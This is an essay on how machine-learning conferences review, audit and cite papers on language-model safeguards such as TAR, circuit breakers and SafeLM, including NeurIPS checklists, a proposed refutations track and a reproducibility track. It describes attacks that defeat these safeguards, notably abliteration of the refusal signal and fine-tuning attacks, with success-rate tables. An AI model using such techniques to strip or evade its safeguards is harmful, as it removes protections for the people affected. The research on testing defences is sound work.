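NeurIPS accepted the papers on circuit breakers and SafeLM, so its rules matter more here than the symposium's. In its 2026 guidelines, NeurIPS tells reviewers to consider whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the authors are "careful and honest" about strengths and weaknesses. Reviewers also judge the work's clarity, significance and originality. One question under significance is whether the submission handles a difficult task better than earlier work.

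The general review criteria are sensible, but they are the same for a safeguard as for a faster way to train a model, and they don't mention threat models or adaptive attacks. Whether anyone asks for a stronger attack therefore depends on which reviewers the paper gets. Safeguards are also hard to compare with each other. Hossain and colleagues checked the original papers for four defences, including TAR and circuit breakers, and found that none of six common measures of safety and usefulness appeared in all four. They say research on tamper resistance is in "a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation".

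Authors must also attach a completed checklist of 16 questions to the paper. Two papers from 2026 reproduce the checklist's guidance along with the authors' answers, though neither has much to do with safeguards. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) studies schemes for paying writers whose work trains AI models. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) deliberately damages small models and compares the resulting errors with those of people who have brain injuries.

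The question on safeguards is whether the paper describes those "put in place for responsible release" of data or models with a high risk of misuse, with pretrained language models as the first example. Authors can answer yes, no or not applicable, which means that the paper poses no such risk. Both teams answered not applicable, and both seem to have been right. Keating and colleagues explained that they had used public-domain books and were releasing no checkpoints, and Roll and colleagues that they had only analysed models that were already public.

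The question is much less informative for a paper whose whole subject is a safeguard. The answer can truthfully be yes because the paper describes a safeguard at length, but that doesn't show whether the safeguard works. The guidance suggests measures such as usage rules, restricted access and safety filters. None of these constrains someone who has downloaded the weights, as was the case with the filters on Alpaca's and Vicuna's demos. The guidance also states that effective safeguards are difficult to provide, and it calls only for a good-faith effort.

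Other items on the checklist are more relevant to the cases so far:

| What authors must answer | What the guidance adds | Where it would have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Do the abstract and introduction reflect the paper's scope? | They should state important assumptions and limitations | Circuit breakers: the abstract omits that the tests used single-turn conversations |
| Does the paper report error bars or similar? | Authors should say what varied, such as the random seed | TAR: the result depended on the order of the attacker's examples |
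| Can others reproduce the main results? | If a model is closed, other researchers should still have some way to verify the results | Cygnet: its makers kept the weights private |
| How much computing did the experiments take? | Authors should disclose whether failed or preliminary experiments took more | Any safeguard whose authors tried several tests and reported the best |

The second row is only an illustration, because TAR was submitted to ICLR, which has its own rules. An unfavourable answer does not necessarily lead to rejection. Keating and colleagues answered no on error bars because calculating them would have taken too much computing for a workshop paper. Reviewers also cannot reject a paper merely because it comes without code, unless the code is central to the contribution. But Carlini could find Sabre's bug only because Diallo and Patras had published their code.

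The organisers come closest to officially acknowledging the incentive problem in their guidance on limitations. They recognise that authors might fear that reviewers will use complete honesty about limitations as grounds for rejection. They warn that reviewers may discover a hidden limitation anyway, and promise that reviewers "will be specifically instructed to not penalize honesty concerning limitations". The organisers evidently think the fear is common enough to need an answer. Their view is useful evidence because they run the system, but they don't say how many authors feel this way or how many leave something out because of it.

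The NeurIPS submission form now has a separate category for negative results, alongside theory, applied work and two others. An audit could fit this category, but for 2026 NeurIPS requires a negative result to change how people think about an important question and to contradict a popular belief. If a group breaks a new safeguard in 2026, after Nasr, Carlini and colleagues have already broken 12, reviewers could fairly say they expected that result. A group that announces a working safeguard doesn't face this objection, because its success would be surprising. As more safeguards fail, further failures may therefore become harder to publish in this category, and claims of success will look more remarkable.

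NeurIPS is also testing AI assistance for reviewers in a randomised experiment in 2026. Volunteers review some papers alone, some with a language model they can use as they like, and some with a model and more structured guidance. The aim is to learn how reviewers work with such a tool, which is a separate question from whether it helps them catch a claim that goes beyond its evidence. Whether it helps probably depends on whether the model has the code as well as the paper.

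### The case for publishing refutations

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), a group based mostly at Stanford, proposed a different remedy in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. They assume that reviewers will always let some bad papers through. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, about a tenfold increase in less than a decade. Even at three reviews each, that requires more than 81,000 reviews, which unpaid reviewers have to write within a few weeks, usually too little time to find a deep flaw and prove it.

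Journal editors can attach a correction to a paper or retract it, but the big machine learning conferences generally can do neither. Once they have accepted a paper, only its authors can withdraw it, and they hardly ever do. ICLR lets anyone comment publicly on submissions, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that few people see these comments and that they have little influence. They cite a submission that an area chair, who oversees a group of reviewers, wanted to reject after such a comment. Others overruled the chair, and the paper received a special distinction. Rylan Schaeffer wrote the comment himself, so this account comes from someone involved in the dispute.

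Under the proposal, a conference would run a separate track for papers that challenge earlier ones. Reviewers would judge each critique on its rigour, whether the flaw concerns a central claim, whether the criticism is constructive, and how influential the original paper was. The original authors would take part in the review. The conference would then link the critique to the original paper, much as a journal links a correction.

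The group deliberately avoided calling this a "reproducibility" track because a result can be reproducible and still misleading. For example, Qi and colleagues' audit of TAR reproduced some of the original figures but still undermined the claim. A claim may also be too vague for anyone to reproduce or refute. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Carlini's complaint about InstaHide, a method for training models on private data. Its authors called it private "without ever saying what that means", so Carlini argued that nobody could publish a paper claiming to break it.

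Schaeffer and colleagues consider three objections to their proposal. The first is that good refutations already get published. They accept that some do, citing an award-winning 2021 critique of reinforcement learning research, but say that others run into reviewers who are indifferent to the original paper or even connected with it. For language model safeguards, the objection is stronger than they allow. ICLR accepted the audit of TAR in the same year as TAR, KDD accepted *TamperBench*, and NeurIPS accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion*. But ETH Zurich's critique of K2 Think and the post *Breaking Circuit Breakers* appeared online without peer review, and neither would have been easy to turn into a conventional conference paper.

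A second worry is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions. The proposed answer is strict review and a right of reply. That would deal with the worst submissions, but it would also add work for reviewers, who are already scarce.

The third objection is that refutations can be wrong too, and this has happened. Critics of *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, a defence for image classifiers, first claimed that it was not robust, but later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claim. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest several rounds of discussion between the critics, the original authors and the reviewers. Qi and colleagues did something like this informally when they checked their set-up with the TAR and RepNoise teams.

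Schaeffer and colleagues would be among the first to benefit from their own proposal. Of the five disputes that their paper describes in most detail, three feature refutations by its own authors, who include Francesco Orabona and David Donoho as well as Schaeffer. The refutations may be correct, but they are hardly a neutral sample. The paper acknowledges relying partly on anecdotes and personal experience, because peer-reviewed evidence about critiques is scarce.

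They also blame the pressure to publish new records quickly, which they think leads some researchers to cut corners. Like Oh, they don't measure the effect of this pressure.

### Do journals do any better?

The comparison with journals makes them look more open to criticism than they are. Metascience's *How should journals handle scientific criticism?*, a conference talk, summarises a study of 330 leading journals in 22 disciplines. Of these, 37% did not accept critiques of published papers. Some of the others limited critiques to as few as 175 words, or accepted them for only two weeks after publication. In a random sample of 2,066 empirical articles from 2018, about 1.9% (roughly 39) had at least one published critique. Authors had replied to 44 of the 58 critiques the researchers found.

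A formal channel for critiques therefore does not guarantee that anyone will use it. If machine learning conferences opened such a channel on similar terms, a paper like Zou and colleagues' on circuit breakers would probably attract a critique anyway, because it was famous and the weights were public, but a typical safeguard paper with a few dozen readers would still go unchecked.

### What NeurIPS adopted

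Later in 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues published the proposal in NeurIPS's position paper track. The conference also held a panel titled *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem* on this paper and two others about the state of the field.

On 4 May 2026, NeurIPS (2026) announced something close to the proposal by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track of that year's conference. The challenge has invited people to repeat published results since 2018, and the track's first papers are due to appear in Sydney between 6 and 13 December 2026. The organisers admit in *MLRC 2026* (NeurIPS, 2026) that the field's taste for novelty doesn't reward this work, since it offers no new method and beats no record. They promise that "negative results and partial failures to reproduce are as valuable as confirmations".

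The track differs from the proposal in several ways, according to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*:

| | Proposed refutations track | NeurIPS reproducibility track, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Wrong or misleading claims, including ones whose experiments are reproducible | Whether published results can be reproduced and how far they generalise |
| Papers it may examine | No date limit given | Papers from top conferences and journals since 2025 |
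| Who reviews | The conference, with the original authors taking part | The journal TMLR first, then a brief check that the paper fits |
| Place of publication | The conference | TMLR, with a presentation at the conference |
| Link to the original paper | Yes | None promised |
| Status | A proposal | An experiment |

The date limit has odd effects. A study of TAR (ICLR 2025) or SafeLM (NeurIPS 2025) would qualify, but a study of circuit breakers alone would not, because that paper dates from 2024. A study of Sabre would not qualify either. Claims that never went through a conference or journal are ineligible, including those in the Alpaca and Vicuna blog posts, all model cards, and all press releases, where much of the strongest wording appeared.

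The requirement to publish in TMLR first has advantages. TMLR reviews papers all year and lets authors revise them, so critics can take the time they need. The requirement also keeps the track from adding much new reviewing. NeurIPS mainly provides visibility, which Schaeffer and colleagues thought the Reproducibility Challenge lacked. However, they also wanted critiques to have the same prestige as other papers, and a presentation outside the conference's proceedings may count for less when a young researcher applies for jobs.

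The call also invites work on using AI to replicate papers automatically, which may matter more than the rest. Qi and colleagues' audit took skilled people a long time. If software could rerun a safeguard's tests with five random seeds overnight, reviewers could ask for this before accepting the paper.

### How often do later papers mention a failure?

A refutation does little good if people keep citing the original without mentioning the refutation. The best-known evidence on this comes from other sciences. In 2021, Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared citations of papers from leading psychology, economics and general science journals that other teams had tried to replicate. The papers that failed to replicate had more citations than the ones that succeeded. The gap remained after the failures were published, and later papers that cited the failed results seldom mentioned the failure.

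They suggested that reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. A made-up rule shows how this could work. Suppose reviewers accept a paper whenever

interest × chance that the result is true ≥ 1.8

Suppose reviewers accept a paper when its interest score multiplied by its chance of being true is at least 1.8. A result with an interest score of 2 then needs a 90% chance of being true, while one with a score of 4 needs only 45%. The more interesting papers would attract more citations and also turn out to be false more often, even though every reviewer applied the same rule.

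Citations of AI safeguards may not follow the same pattern as citations in psychology. Psychologists usually cite an experiment as evidence that something is true. Machine learning researchers also cite a defence because they have broken it or because it is a convenient comparison. Some citations of circuit breakers, for example, probably come from people who attacked them. A high citation count for a broken safeguard is therefore much weaker evidence that readers still believe in it.

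Schaeffer and colleagues give two examples from machine learning. A 2014 paper on Doc2Vec, a way of turning documents into lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, although its second author has said publicly that the first author's results were not reproducible. Readers can find this out only by piecing together comments online. In the second example, a critique of a famous paper on why image classifiers are so easy to fool has 2% as many citations as the original.

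Neither example proves much by itself. Many people who cite Doc2Vec presumably want to credit the idea, which works well enough whether or not the original results were correct. A short comment would get far fewer citations than the paper it discusses even if every reader knew about both. A count of how many of the 14,000 citing papers repeat the disputed results would be useful.

Sabre is a more direct case, and it involves a safeguard. Carlini pointed out that Diallo and Patras compared their method with ME-Net, an earlier defence for image classifiers, without telling readers that others had already broken it. A broken defence offers little protection against a good attack, so using one as a baseline makes the new defence look better than it should. The omission may have been innocent. Authors often take their baselines from the last paper on the subject, and if that paper didn't mention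 the failure, they repeat the omission.

### Five papers that used TAR or circuit breakers

For language models, one can at least look at how a few later papers handle safeguards that failed an audit. The five below all appeared in 2025 or 2026, and each tested TAR, circuit breakers or both:

| Paper | How it used the safeguards | How they did |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 2025 | Circuit breakers as a baseline and as an addition to filtering; left out TAR | Weaker than filtering against retraining, but useful in combination |
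| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Circuit breakers as a target | Failed |
| Hossain and colleagues, 2026 | Both as targets | Both failed under the worst attack; TAR kept some refusals on average |
| Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026 | Both as entries in a ranking | Both scored below an ordinary Llama model |
| Kuo and colleagues, 2026 | TAR as a target | Weakened, but held up better than a rival |

None of the five papers presents either safeguard as a plain success, and at least three mention earlier problems. O'Brien and colleagues gave the audits as one reason for leaving out TAR. Hossain and colleagues write that unreliable testing of tamper resistance has already led to "contested and overturned conclusions". *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026), the last paper in the table, notes in a caption that small adjustments to fine-tuning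 had defeated such safeguards before.

That is a better record than Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's work would suggest, but the sample is small and not random. All five papers are about testing safeguards, so their authors knew the literature and had good reason to mention past failures, which make their own work look more necessary. The papers also aren't fully independent, since Stephen Casper worked on both the first and the third. The papers most likely to leave out an audit are those on other subjects that mention TAR once, in a list of promising safeguards. This sample includes none of them, so it can't be used to estimate how common the omission is.

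Kuo and colleagues' results also show why it can be hard to sort citations into successes and failures. They trained TAR into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and did the same with SEAM, a safeguard intended to ruin the model if someone retrains it for harm. Then they attacked both without any retraining. Their main attack was abliteration, which removes the internal signal behind refusals. They tried it at 96 settings, and counted a request as a success if any of them worked. These are the attack success rates before and after, in per cent:

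| Set of harmful requests | Ordinary Llama | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |
| AdvBench | 5 → 97 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 → 97 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 33 |

A researcher could accurately quote the same table to cite TAR as a failure, using the 62% figure, or as a success, using the 26% figure against 85% for the ordinary model.

TAR's threat model covered only fine-tuning, so its developers never claimed that it would stop abliteration. Kuo and colleagues reply that anyone with the weights can use abliteration, that it costs very little, and that attackers would probably try it before fine-tuning. They are right about what attackers would do, so their result is a good reason not to rely on TAR alone, but it doesn't refute the developers' narrower claim. A later paper that cites the result as "TAR fails" would lose that distinction.

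In the HarmBench row, the model with TAR complied with 29% of the requests before any attack, and ordinary Llama with 7%. Qi and colleagues had found a similar problem in the released TAR checkpoints. But Kuo and colleagues write in their abstract that their attacks raised success rates "from below 10%", which isn't true of this row. The table above also puts TAR's rate after abliteration at 33%, while another table in the same paper gives 77% for what is described as the same search. For AdvBench, the two figures are 62% and 68%. One of the HarmBench figures must be a mistake or come from a different set-up. TAR nearly stopped the attack if the rate was 33%, but mostly failed if it was 77%.

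A paper about the weakness of safeguards can have a loose abstract too, and reviewers need to check its numbers just as carefully. Kuo and colleagues also had a safeguard of their own to promote, and a new safeguard looks more valuable if the existing ones fail. Theirs trains a model against abliteration, can be added to TAR or SEAM, and lowers the success of their attacks by 10 to 20%.

There may be no systematic study of how papers cite AI safeguards after someone breaks them. The large audits come closest, but they only record which safeguards break. TAR would be a convenient place to start. A researcher could collect every paper that cites it, on any subject, and have two people independently note whether each paper relies on TAR's claim, disputes it, or just mentions it, and whether it reports the audit. Papers written before the audit would serve as a comparison, as would citations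 of a similar safeguard that nobody has yet broken, if the researcher could find one.
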